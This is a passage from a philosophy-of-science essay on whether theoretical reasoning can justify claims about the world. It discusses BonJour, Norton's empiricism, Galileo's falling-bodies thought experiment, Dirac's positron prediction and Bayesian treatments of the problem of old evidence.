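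They also distinguish between using a rule and believing that the rule is good. A mechanical calculator adds according to rules built into its gears, but nothing inside it represents those rules. Our ancestors likewise reasoned for millions of years before the Greeks wrote down any principles of logic. When someone infers a conclusion by such a rule, her premises are her reasons for it, even if she doesn't also believe that they support it. Step 3 of BonJour's argument would then be wrong if it means that people need a justified belief in a principle before they can infer anything.

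People have to reason to judge whether a rule has worked, and their reasoning may use the rule they are judging. Devitt and Roberts suggest that people can rely on some rules while judging others. They borrow an image from the positivist Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors rebuilding a boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. They admit that this won't always work for the most basic rules, but say the resulting circularity is just as much a problem for rationalists.

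BonJour replies that a belief "answers" to experience only through inference. Suppose someone believes that all ravens are black and sees a white one. Experience gives her only the white raven. She has to infer that it conflicts with her belief, and then infer that she should change something. If she concludes that a rule is reliable because it has worked so far, that is an inductive inference too. Murphy (2015) quotes Devitt himself stating the worry that such justifications "depend on the links themselves being justified". BonJour adds that without a priori insight, no particular prediction follows from the web of beliefs.

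Quine's defenders have part of an answer. Carlson, in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that Quine distinguished the structure of the web from the way experience confirms it. Logic could therefore hold the other beliefs together and still be open to revision. But this does not explain why it was reasonable to use logic before anyone had compared its results with experience. Devitt can say that people were reasonable to use their rules because the rules were reliable, even though nobody had evidence of this. This view is tenable, but it implies that the rules had some authority before experience had given anyone a reason to trust them.

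### Rules that are reasonable by default

Other philosophers openly accept this conclusion and say that some rules are *default reasonable*, meaning that a person may use them without evidence unless she has a reason to doubt them. A dialogue by Lewis Carroll suggests why something like this must be right. Achilles gets a tortoise to accept P and "If P, then Q", but the tortoise won't accept Q until Achilles adds another premise, that if both of those are true, then Q is true. The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for a further premise connecting all three to Q. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise will never reach Q unless at some point it simply infers Q from the premises it has accepted.

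Paul Boghossian has tried to explain which inferences a person may simply make. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, explains why this is difficult. Validity is not enough, because someone could leap from the axioms of arithmetic to a theorem that takes hundreds of pages to prove. But if she must also know that her premises support her conclusion, we rule out inferences by small children and by the dog in an ancient story associated with the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog chased its prey to where the road split into three, sniffed at two of the roads, and ran down the third without sniffing.

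Boghossian proposed that following certain rules is part of having a concept. Someone who saw no connection between "If P, then Q; P" and "Q" would not understand "if", so nobody can blame a person who does understand it for making the inference. He had to exclude defective concepts, such as that of the wartime insult "Boche", whose users inferred that a man was cruel from the fact that he was German. Timothy Williamson objected that an expert could understand "if" and still refuse to make the inference because of some theory about logic. Wright thinks the proposal can survive this objection, since people should normally use words according to their meaning. But he adds that the proposal shows only that a person who makes the inference is not being irresponsible, not that she has a reason to believe the conclusion.

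The proposal also does little to justify induction. A person can understand "emerald", "green" and "all" without expecting the emeralds of 2051 to be green. If defenders of default reasonableness simply declare that she may expect this, an astrologer can declare that he may trust horoscopes. They can point to plenty of evidence against horoscopes, but before 2050 they can have no such evidence against the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue.

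Default reasonableness exposes a weakness in BonJour's last step, where he offers a choice between a priori justification and scepticism. *Essays on A Priori Knowledge and Justification*, a review of Casullo's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions that some justification may be neither a priori nor empirical. If people may use a rule without evidence of any kind, an empiricist can avoid scepticism without believing in rational insight, though not by relying on observation alone.

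### Is the distinction important?

Williamson agrees that a priori and empirical knowledge differ, but he thinks the difference matters about as much as the difference between bushes and other plants. He imagines a man called Norman who has learned to recognise red things and crimson things, but has never considered whether all crimson things are red. Norman pictures something crimson, sees that it is red, and concludes that all crimson things are red. He then pictures a recent volume of the reference book *Who's Who* and concludes that all recent volumes are red. Philosophers would traditionally call his knowledge about crimson a priori and his knowledge about the books empirical, yet he seems to have reached both conclusions in the same way.

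In Williamson's account, Norman's past experience taught him what the words mean and also trained his imagination, though he isn't using any particular memory as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone who can judge lengths by eye imagines two marks nine inches apart. She can tell that they are at least nineteen centimetres apart and further apart than the front and back legs of an ant.

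Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, denies that Norman learns anything about *Who's Who* this way. If Norman pictured a red Volkswagen Beetle, he could not conclude that all Beetles are red. To generalise from one imagined book, he needs to know that the volumes share a colour and that the one he has pictured is typical, and he could know that only from experience. He could generalise about crimson by thinking, because the knowledge he needs there is that every shade of crimson belongs to the same broader colour. Boghossian adds that if Norman calls up a reliable picture of the books, he is remembering what they look like, even if he doesn't remember seeing any particular copy.

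He also thinks that Williamson's description of the case depends on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no reason to think the process reliable. Wright, too, doubts that Williamson's objections to Boghossian are independent of his general theory of knowledge. Jenkins and Kasaki argue in *The traditional conception of the a priori* (2015) that philosophers can resist Williamson's arguments, and that his view is closer to Kant's than it first appears.

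Boghossian seems right about the books, but Williamson has described something common. When the physicist pictures particles drifting across two feet of air, he relies on years of watching smoke and dust move, though he couldn't list the occasions. His judgement is empirical on Boghossian's account, but he has no data to show the doctor. Whether she should trust it depends on how good his judgement is in similar cases, which she could test by asking him to predict where smoke will go.

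### Arguments with empirical premises

Scientists' evidence that a comet or asteroid hit the Earth about 66 million years ago includes clusters of carbon atoms found in sediment from China and Japan. Boghossian uses this case to explain how an inference carries support from something people have observed, the clusters, to something nobody observed, the collision. The scientists' observations justify the premise that the clusters are there. That justification stays with the premise in memory, even if they forget looking at the samples, and helps to justify their conclusion when they infer that a collision best explains the clusters.

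The physicist's argument about masks works in the same way, and none of these philosophers has grounds to dismiss it merely because it is theory. Hume attributed inferences from cause to effect to habit, but he expected sensible people to keep making them. For a positivist, the deductive steps only bring out what the premises already contain, so anyone who has evidence for the premises has evidence for the conclusion. Devitt rejects a priori justification, but on his view the physicist's measurements, the doctor's trials and the logic they both use belong to one web, so the doctor has no principled way to count the trials and ignore the rest. BonJour would add that the doctor needs a priori principles to learn anything about next winter from the trials. If the rules of inference are reasonable by default, the physicist may use them too. Williamson thinks it matters little whether we call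 the physicist's steps a priori.

The positions differ over arguments that have no empirical premises, such as an argument for giving grue a low prior. BonJour and Kant think that pure reasoning can support claims about the world, while Hume, the positivists and Devitt deny it. Most arguments about medicine or physics do have empirical premises.

The rules of probability also limit how a person can respond to an argument with empirical premises. Let A be the claim that infected people breathe out the virus on particles, B the claim that masks catch a useful share of those particles, and C the claim that masks prevent some infections. Then:

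P(C) ≥ P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The right-hand side is the probability that all three claims are true, and C can't be less probable than that. Suppose that after reading the trials, the doctor gives A a credence of 0.95, B a credence of 0.9 if A is true, and C a credence of 0.8 if both are true. Her credence that masks prevent some infections must then be at least 0.684. If she says it is 0.2, she has to change at least one of her figures.

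The formula doesn't determine which of her four figures should change. She might raise her credence in C, or she might trust the trials and decide that masks catch fewer particles than she thought. Both responses are consistent, and in both she treats the argument as relevant. If she keeps all four and says that the physicist has offered only a theory, her credences break the rules of probability.

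A valid argument can also fail to add support for its conclusion. Wright notes that this happens when someone needs justification for the conclusion before she can have any for the premises. Suppose the physicist argued that masks can block the virus because they did so in a certain hospital. If his only reason for the premise was that fewer masked nurses fell ill, and he credited the masks because he already assumed they can block the virus, the doctor would gain no new reason to believe the conclusion. His actual premises don't have this fault, because people can measure what an infected person breathes out, and how much of it gets through a piece of cloth, without knowing whether masks prevent infections. If the doctor suspects that too much air leaks around the edges, she can ask someone to measure that too.

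## Has reasoning ahead of observation ever discovered facts?

If pure reasoning could support claims about the world, as Kant and BonJour thought, somebody should have discovered a fact that way by now. Norton has looked for such discoveries and thinks there are none. Under his material theory of induction, facts learned from experience justify our inferences. His book *small-e empiricism* makes the strongest current case against treating theory as an independent source of support.

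Norton holds that experience gives inductive support to contingent claims, including claims that go far beyond anything people have observed, and that nothing else supports them. He writes "empiricism" with a small "e" to distinguish this view from "Big-E Empiricism", the sceptical view that experience teaches us only about experience itself. Norton thinks that scientists have learned about distant black holes, for example. He counts as experience any physical process that connects us continuously with the thing we are studying, even if it bypasses the human senses. A detector that registers gravitational waves from colliding black holes therefore provides experience of them, although human senses cannot detect the waves.

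### Norton's case

He first argues that people who claim to learn about the world without experience are "only wise after the fact". They derive what observers have already found, then fail when they go further. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were six planets, the number then known. Geometers had proved that there are only five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical regular polygons. Kepler nested the five solids between six spheres, and the sizes of the spheres roughly matched the planets' orbits. His scheme left no room for a seventh planet, but astronomers later found Uranus and Neptune.

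Einstein's early work drew closely on experimental results, but after completing his theory of gravitation he came to trust mathematical simplicity instead. In a lecture at Oxford in 1933 he said he believed "that pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". He could point out that his own theory of gravitation and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism were the simplest laws of their kinds. He then used simplicity to guide his search for a unified field theory, which would cover both forces, and was still searching when he died in 1955.

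Norton's most revealing example is the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who claimed in 1933 to have calculated how fast the galaxies are moving apart without using any astronomical observations. His answer was between 500 and 1,000 kilometres per second for each megaparsec of distance (about 3.3 million light years). This agreed with the value Edwin Hubble had published in 1929, and Eddington called the agreement striking. But Hubble's value was roughly ten times too large because he had misjudged the distances to the galaxies, and an independent calculation would be unlikely to contain the same error. Norton suspects that Eddington had adjusted his reasoning to fit the accepted figure, perhaps without realising it. If he would have reached that figure whether or not it was right, his calculation was not evidence for it.

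Norton next argues that only empirical methods can correct their own mistakes. In 2011 physicists seemed to have found neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, travelling faster than light. They checked each stage of the measurement and found faults in the timing equipment. Astronomers likewise traced Hubble's error to the stars he had used to judge distance. Someone whose intuition about nature turns out to be wrong can only say that he must have misread it, and he usually needs an observation to discover the mistake.

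He also argues that the other methods have no physical channel to what they describe. Light, sound and X-rays carry information from objects to observers, and physicists can explain how. They know of nothing that could carry information from a law of nature to someone who is merely thinking about it. Norton compares this with astrology, which we have reason to reject because physicists know of no way the planets' positions at a person's birth could shape that person's life.

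The argument about channels works well against a special faculty of insight but not against an ordinary calculation, because the calculation's premises may include information gathered with a telescope or a thermometer. Challenging Norton's thesis would require a case in which thinking added information about the world that was not already in the premises.

### Galileo's falling stones

The most famous candidate comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* of 1638. As Galileo reports him, Aristotle held that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights, so a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. One of Galileo's characters says he has tested this and found it false. Another, Salviati, replies that they can refute it without any experiment. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, sets out the argument one line at a time. Slightly simplified, it runs:

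1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
2. If a faster-falling body is joined to a slower one, the pair falls at a speed between the two, because each affects the other.
3. The joined pair is heavier than either body alone.
4. A large stone falls with a speed of 8, and a smaller, lighter one with a speed of 4.
5. From 2 and 4, the joined stones fall more slowly than 8.
6. From 1 and 3, the joined stones fall faster than 8.

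Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so at least one of the first four lines is false. Galileo rejects line 1, which is Aristotle's. If speed is strictly proportional to weight, the joined stones should fall at a speed of 12, but by Galileo's second line they should fall at a speed between 4 and 8.

As in Duhem's problem, the contradiction does not determine which premise to reject. Schrenk points out that an Aristotelian can deny line 2. If the joined stones have become a single body, that body has its own natural speed, above 8, and no slower stone holds it back. If they are still two bodies, the Aristotelian can deny line 3 instead, because no single body has their combined weight.

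The Aristotelian then has to say when two stones become one, and Galileo accidentally suggests an answer. Salviati remarks that a small stone lying on a large one adds to its weight on a balance, but doesn't press on it while both are falling. An Aristotelian could therefore say that stones joined on the ground are one body and stones joined in mid-air are two. The philosopher Simon Blackburn makes such answers look desperate with a version of the thought experiment in which a falling dumbbell's connecting rod gets thinner and thinner until someone snips it. It is hard to believe that the two halves suddenly slow down at that moment. Schrenk agrees, but he thinks we can rule out this sudden slowing only from experience.

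Galileo's argument did not prove Aristotle wrong by logic alone. But it would still give someone who had never dropped two stones good reason to doubt Aristotle, because the ways to avoid its conclusion are so implausible.

Galileo went on to conclude that large and small bodies fall at the same speed. This doesn't follow merely from Aristotle's being wrong, since lighter bodies might fall faster. Schrenk shows that reversing the argument would rule out that possibility, if we accept its other premises. Norton pointed out in 1996 that Galileo also needs the premise that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight. This is the easiest premise for a critic to deny, and in air it is false, because a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one of the same weight.

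El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, traces the argument to a manuscript from about 1590, when Galileo believed that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their density, not all at the same speed. The thought experiment can't refute this belief, because joining a dense body to a less dense one produces a pair of intermediate density, which under that law should fall at an intermediate speed. Galileo applied the argument only to bodies of the same material, a restriction that most philosophers who discuss it leave out.

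By 1638 Galileo had changed his mind about density, and El Skaf shows that he relied on observations to support the new law. In mercury, gold sinks and copper floats. But in air, he wrote, a gold ball falling 100 cubits, some 50 metres, would land ahead of a copper one by less than the width of four fingers. The differences shrink as the medium gets thinner, so he thought it highly probable that they would vanish in a vacuum. He added that when a lead ball and an inflated bladder fall together, the gap between them grows as a proportion of the distance fallen. Their densities stay the same, so he attributed this to air resistance, which increases as they speed up.

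### What did Galileo see?

Brown, Norton's main opponent in the dispute over thought experiments, argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that Galileo had a priori knowledge of a law of nature. He thinks the knowledge was not empirical because nobody collected new data between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's. He also argues that it was not a truth of logic, because red things might have fallen faster than blue ones. That would involve no contradiction, since tying two red things together doesn't make something redder.

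To explain how anyone could know such a thing, Brown draws on the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who thought people can perceive mathematical objects with something like a sense. These objects are abstract, with no location in space or time. Brown thinks laws of nature are abstract too, since he takes them to be relations between properties. If people can perceive mathematical objects, he suggests, they may be able to perceive laws as well. He accepts that such perceptions can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

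In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton replies that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form, which can transform what people already know but can't give them new information about nature. He has been able to restate every thought experiment he has examined as an ordinary argument. He also collects thought experiments that contradict each other.

Suppose a rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v, which produces a lift of mv. If its radius doubles and its rate of turning halves, it moves twice as much air at half the speed, and the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. Repeating this forever makes the rotor infinitely large and stops it turning, yet it seems that it should still produce the same lift. But a stationary rotor produces no lift however many times its size doubles, so an infinitely large one should produce none either.

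On Norton's account, at least one of these arguments must have a false premise or a bad inference, and people can look for it. One likely mistake is the assumption that whatever is true of every finite rotor is also true of an infinite one. On Brown's account, somebody has misperceived a law, and it is hard to see how we could find out who. Brown replies that people were right to trust their eyes long before they understood how vision works. Norton answers that even then they knew when not to trust them, such as in poor light, and that nobody has comparable knowledge of when perception of laws fails.

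Brown's best objection is that restating a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that it was one. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at their shapes. If somebody showed that counting their molecules would always give the same answer, it wouldn't follow that we had been counting molecules. He also describes a picture that shows why the numbers from 1 to n add up to n²/2 + n/2. The usual proof uses mathematical induction, but when Brown asks mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, about half say they don't.

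These examples are good evidence that people don't always reach a conclusion through the argument a philosopher would write down for it. But the dispute over empiricism is about what justifies the conclusion, and on that question Norton has the better case. In the early manuscript, Galileo defended line 2 by describing a piece of wood and an inflated bladder tied together and falling through air, so he did not rely on insight alone. Brown can say that Galileo misperceived the law in 1590 and perceived it correctly later. But the thought experiment was the same both times, so it can't be how he told the true law from the false one.

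### Dirac and the positron

Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron is a harder case for Norton, because Dirac described the particle before anyone knew it existed. In 1928 he published an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with Einstein's special theory of relativity. In relativity, a particle's energy E depends on its momentum p, its mass m and the speed of light c:

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

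Every positive solution for E therefore has a negative counterpart. Physicists could ignore the negative solutions in older physics, because a particle's energy changed smoothly and could never cross the gap between positive and negative values. But in quantum mechanics an electron can jump across the gap, so Dirac's equation seemed to imply that every electron would soon drop to a negative energy and ordinary atoms could not last.

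Dirac proposed that nearly all the negative-energy states were full. Under the exclusion principle, no two electrons can occupy the same state, so ordinary electrons could not fall into the full ones. If one of these states were empty, the hole would behave like a particle with positive charge. The only positive particle physicists knew of was the proton, so in 1930 Dirac suggested that the holes were protons, although a proton is nearly 2,000 times as heavy as an electron.

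Robert Oppenheimer calculated that if the holes in Dirac's theory were protons, electrons would fall into them so quickly that ordinary matter would disappear. Hermann Weyl showed that, according to Dirac's equation, a hole must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931 Dirac gave up the idea that the holes were protons and predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. The next year Carl Anderson, who was photographing the tracks of cosmic rays in California and wasn't looking for Dirac's particle, found one. Its track bent in a magnetic field as a positive particle's would, but it was much too light to be a proton.

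Dirac could not have adjusted his reasoning to fit this discovery, as Norton suspects Eddington did with Hubble's. Norton can reply that Dirac's premises came from experience. He argues in his book that Einstein accepted the principle of relativity on empirical grounds, and that Werner Heisenberg built his version of quantum mechanics to summarise measurements of the light hydrogen emits. The exclusion principle also came from studying the light that atoms emit, and Dirac's equation had already accounted for the electron's magnetism. Dirac gave much of the credit to mathematical beauty, but these results gave other physicists reasons to take his equation seriously.

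This is a good defence of the thesis that support comes only from experience. But it doesn't follow that people should ignore reasoning until an observation confirms it, because here the reasoning was right a year before the observation.

### Is the survey fair?

If Dirac's success counts as a success for experience because he started from measurements, Norton has to treat the failures the same way. Kepler began with the measured sizes of the planets' orbits. Eddington said his data came from the laboratory. Einstein's search for a unified theory began with two theories that had passed many tests, and he claimed that past experience justified his trust in simplicity. For the survey to be a fair test, Norton needs a way to classify these attempts that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

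He could ask how much support from experience each essential premise had. The premises behind Dirac's equation had a lot. Einstein's belief that the laws of nature are the simplest possible had little, since he was generalising from a few successes. This seems a sensible way to tell the cases apart, but it makes the difference one of degree. Einstein's mistake then looks like a weak inductive inference, which any empiricist could make, rather than an example of what happens to people who abandon experience.

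A fair survey would also count conjectures that failed despite starting from careful observation. Le Verrier reasoned about Mercury much as he had about Uranus, but inferred a planet that didn't exist. Enrico Fermi wrongly thought he had produced element 93. In the paper where he predicted the positron, Dirac also argued that isolated magnetic poles could exist, and said it would be surprising if nature had made no use of the possibility. Physicists have searched for them since without a confirmed discovery.

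Norton admits that empirical methods sometimes fail, but says they are self-correcting. People can also correct an argument by thinking. Oppenheimer and Weyl, for example, found Dirac's mistake about protons without a new experiment, although Oppenheimer relied on the familiar fact that matter lasts. If an argument has explicit premises and steps, other people can check them. Norton's complaint applies better to an intuition that its owner can't break into steps.

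Even a long list of failures would not show that such arguments give no support. Suppose physicists use theory to predict 100 new particles, each of which they would otherwise have given a 1 percent chance of existing, and experimenters find 20 of them. Eighty of the predictions failed, but a prediction would still have raised the odds that a particle exists from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of about 25. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real successes and failures. To show that the arguments were worthless, a historian would have to find that the predicted particles turned up no more often than physicists would have expected without the arguments.

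Norton himself makes a related point against sceptics who argue that present theories will prove false because most past ones did. In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) objects that they neglect the strength of the evidence for present theories and rely instead on weaker, indirect evidence from past failures. By the same reasoning, Eddington's failure is a poor reason to reject a new theoretical argument whose premises have good support. Norton could reply that an appeal to pure insight offers no evidence to examine, which is a fair answer to Brown but not to someone whose premises came from measurements.

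### Source and support

Norton holds that all support for a contingent claim must ultimately come from experience, so theory is not an *independent* source of support. He explicitly allows that support to pass through other propositions, and he says that a thought experiment can establish a contingent truth if its premises are rich enough and its reasoning is good. He would have to deny this if he held the strong claim, which is easy to confuse with his thesis, that an argument gives no reason to change one's confidence in a statement of fact.

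The doctor therefore can't use Norton's book to dismiss the physicist, who started from measurements. She could use it against someone who argued that masks must work because nature prefers simple solutions, unless that person could give evidence that nature does.

Norton describes support as a relation between propositions, and says little about how people should form their beliefs beyond quoting Hume's maxim that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". But following that maxim sometimes means changing one's mind because of an argument, as Dirac did when he gave up the idea that the holes in his theory were protons, a year before Anderson photographed the track of a positron.

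## Does working out what a theory implies count in its favour?

Oppenheimer and Weyl used calculations to take support away from one of Dirac's ideas, but a calculation can also add support to a theory. The standard example is Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, slowly moves around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier found that some was left over. Astronomers later put the remainder at about 43 seconds of arc per century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

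On 18 November 1915 Einstein presented a derivation of the missing 43 seconds from his new theory of gravitation, general relativity. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a manuscript from 1913 in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory and found that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 seconds. Einstein used virtually the same method in 1915, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022).

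The observations of Mercury's orbit were old, but Einstein had a new theory and had worked out what it implied about them. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, says that practically all physicists regard Mercury's orbit as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of starlight.

### The problem of old evidence

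In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't make sense of this. Let H be general relativity and E the unexplained movement of Mercury's perihelion. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) was 1. Someone who is certain of E is also certain of it on the supposition that H is true, so P(E | H) was 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

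By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit gave Einstein's theory no support. Glymour's other examples include Copernicus, who argued for his theory from observations that astronomers had collected over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published. Allowing for slight uncertainty about an observation helps little, because if P(E) is 0.99, learning E for certain can multiply the probability of H by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

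In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber found two problems in Glymour's argument. The first, which Sprenger (2015) calls the *dynamic* problem in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, is to explain why Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose in November 1915. The second, the *static* problem, is to explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for the theory, even though physicists have known about both the orbit and the derivation for a century and neither changes their minds any more.

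A natural answer to the static problem is to ask how much E would raise someone's credence in H if she didn't already know E. Howson once defended this answer. But there may be no definite amount, because a person's beliefs depend on one another. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann 2019) quotes Ellery Eells's objection that without E she might never have thought of H, and that in some cases knowing E might once have saved her life, so that without it she would have no credences at all. Garber was willing to assume that some version of the answer would work, but he pointed out that it would not solve the dynamic problem, since Einstein's confidence actually rose even though he already knew about Mercury.

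### Learning that one statement follows from another

Garber's solution is that Einstein did learn something in November 1915, namely that H entails E. We can call this statement L, for "logical link".

A standard Bayesian can't learn L, because L is a mathematical truth and the rules of probability give every such truth a credence of 1. She is assumed to be logically omniscient, so she would see everything general relativity implied as soon as she thought of it, and her first credence in it would already take Mercury into account. Glymour's conclusion is therefore correct for her. A similar point applies to a person who builds a theory to fit a known fact. She knows from the start that it fits, so noticing the fit should not make her more confident.

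Garber thought it was absurd to demand logical omniscience of anyone. Under the usual rules, a person who doesn't know the smallest prime number above a million is irrational, while a person who doesn't know how many books the Library of Congress holds is merely uninformed. He proposed that we think of Bayesian reasoning as a pocket calculator rather than the program of a perfect scientific robot. A scientist enters only the statements that matter to her problem. She can enter the theory H, the evidence E and the claim L that H entails E as three separate statements, and leave out the mathematics that makes L true. Without that mathematics, she can give L a credence of 0.4 without breaking any rule. To make L behave like an entailment, Garber added the requirement that anyone certain of H and L must be certain of E.

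He then proved that for nearly any H and E, there are credences that meet these requirements, make E certain, and still make H more probable given L. In his example, H and L each have a probability of 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Learning L therefore raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The rise depends on how much more likely L is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose a physicist in early November 1915 knows about Mercury and gives general relativity a credence of 0.10. She thinks the theory has a 50 percent chance of yielding the 43 seconds if it is true. It might not, since unseen matter near the sun could be causing part of the movement. She gives it a 10 percent chance of yielding the right figure by luck if it is false. If she then derives the figure, the likelihood ratio is 5, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9 and her credence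 rises to about 0.36.

If the calculation had not produced the 43 seconds, the ratio would have been 0.5/0.9, and her credence would have dropped to about 0.06. Before anyone did the calculation, she gave it a 14 percent chance of success. The average of 0.36 and 0.06, weighted by the chances she gave to success and failure, is the 0.10 she started with. She therefore couldn't have expected the calculation to raise her credence on average, and the same is true of an experiment.

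### When does a derivation help?

Garber proved that learning L *can* raise the probability of H, but he did not say when it should. Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap in the same year with the condition that a theory becomes no less probable when we learn that it implies either E or its opposite, without learning which. Sprenger objects that this confuses whether a theory is worth working on with whether it is probable. Scientists do well to work on theories that make definite predictions, but a theory that says more has more ways of being wrong. The condition also has the strange consequence that if a theory is equally likely to imply E and to imply its opposite, learning L must at least double its probability. The condition therefore can't hold for any such theory that starts above 50 percent.

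Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson offered weaker conditions in 2015. They replaced entailment with the looser idea that a theory adequately explains the evidence, and they brought in the theory's best rival. Someone's credence in general relativity might depend on the two explanations like this (the figures are invented):

| | Rival also explains Mercury | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity explains Mercury | 15% | 40% |
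| General relativity does not | 2% | 10% |

They require each figure in the top row (40 and 15) to be greater than each figure in the bottom row (10 and 2), except that the 15 and the 10 may be equal. A person who learns that general relativity explains Mercury, but nothing about the rival, will have a credence somewhere between the two top figures. If she learns that it doesn't, her credence will be between the two bottom ones. So learning that general relativity explains Mercury raises her credence, however likely she thinks it is that the rival does too.

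Eva and Hartmann noticed that these conditions set no upper limit on the 15, so it could be 60. Oddly, someone who thought both theories probably explained Mercury might then lose confidence in general relativity on learning that only general relativity did. Eva and Hartmann repair this by making the 15 and the 10 equal, but they prefer a simpler account, in which scientists care whether H is the only available hypothesis that accounts for E. By 1915, Le Verrier's extra planet and a supposed ring of matter around the sun were no longer serious competitors. Their account assumes only that H is more probable if it is the sole explanation than if it isn't. This condition is very plausible, but it is mathematically equivalent to saying that learning H is the sole explanation raises H's probability, which is close to what they set out to explain.

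Sprenger's conditions do more to explain the rise. He considers a scientist who understands the theories but has not heard about E and has not worked out everything the theories imply. The first condition is Garber's requirement that H and L together make E certain. The second is that if H is false, L is irrelevant to E. Suppose you know that Steven has cancelled his skiing trip, and he tells you that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. This shouldn't change your opinion about whether he will buy a jacket. The third is:

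P(E | H, not-L) < [ P(not-L | not-H) / P(L | not-H) ] × [ P(L | H) / P(not-L | H) ]

If L is equally likely whether or not H is true, the right-hand side of this condition is 1. The condition then requires only that E wouldn't be certain under H if H didn't entail it. The three conditions together imply that P(H | E, L) is greater than P(H | E).

A ratio of 5 could arise if this scientist, before doing the mathematics, thinks that general relativity gives Mercury's extra movement a 20 percent chance. The derivation raises that to 100 percent and doesn't change the chance under rival theories. If learning L alone doesn't change how likely she thinks H is, the derivation makes E five times as favourable to general relativity as she had thought.

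### Is Sprenger's scientist the right one?

Pregel (2023) objects that Sprenger has solved a different problem. The dynamic problem concerns a person who knew about Mercury all along, whereas Sprenger's proof assumes that she did not. Pregel describes the proof correctly, but its result can still be applied to someone who already knew E. Suppose a physicist's actual credences in 1915 were the ones Sprenger's scientist would have after learning only E. Then she was certain of E throughout, and the derivation changed her credence in H from P(H | E) to P(H | E, L), which Sprenger shows to be higher.

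The problem is the supposition. Eva and Hartmann object that Sprenger's description doesn't determine a single set of credences, since scientists who understand the same theories and data often disagree about how probable the theories are. They also doubt the third condition, because someone sitting at her desk can be nearly certain that it is sunny outside even though sitting at a desk has no bearing on the weather. That example matters only when L is less likely if H is true, and it is hard to see why anyone would have thought so about general relativity and Mercury. The objection about vagueness is more serious, although it applies to most priors.

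### Kinney's objection to explanations that only make something likely

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, grants for the sake of argument that Garber's solution works when a theory entails the evidence. He denies that anyone has extended it to theories that only make the evidence likely.

Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer and then discover that smoking explains lung cancer. Should they become more confident that the patient smokes? Kinney says that if they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, their confidence should already reflect those frequencies, and the discovery gives them no further reason to raise it. If they have only just learned the frequencies, they have new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

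In the remaining case, there are no frequencies to rely on. Two materials are stored together once, and the warehouse burns down. Chemists later develop a theory on which the two materials will probably catch fire when they are close together. Hartmann and Fitelson need the theory to be more likely to explain this fire if it is true than if it is false. The claim that true theories of such events tend to explain them can't justify this, because in this example nobody has seen another such event. If the chemists point to more general facts about what burns, they are relying on frequencies again. Nor can they appeal to what another scientist told them, because somebody had to be the first to find the explanation.

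Kinney argues against Sprenger that truth and explanatory power needn't go together. Economists use Harold Hotelling's model to explain why electronics shops cluster on the same London street, even though it falsely assumes that customers live along a line and care only about distance. If false theories explain as well as true ones, Sprenger's third condition amounts to saying that E is more probable when H explains it than when H doesn't, and Kinney thinks the frequencies make this untrue. He concludes that the fault is in Bayesian confirmation theory, which represents how probable something is but not whether it has that probability by accident or because of a law.

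His argument is persuasive about the word "explains". But a scientist can also discover by calculation *how* probable a theory makes a result, and this is an ordinary deduction even though its conclusion contains a probability. Suppose the doctor knows of an old trial in which families wore masks at home and fell ill as often as other families. She had thought this result had a 10 percent chance if masks work and a 50 percent chance if they don't, so the trial had lowered her credence that masks work from 50 percent to 17 percent. The physicist then calculates, from the size of the trial and the hours the families spent asleep without masks, that the result had a 40 percent chance even if masks work. If she accepts his calculation, her credence should rise to 44 percent, although she has learned no new data about how often people who wear masks fall ill.

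### Howson's objections

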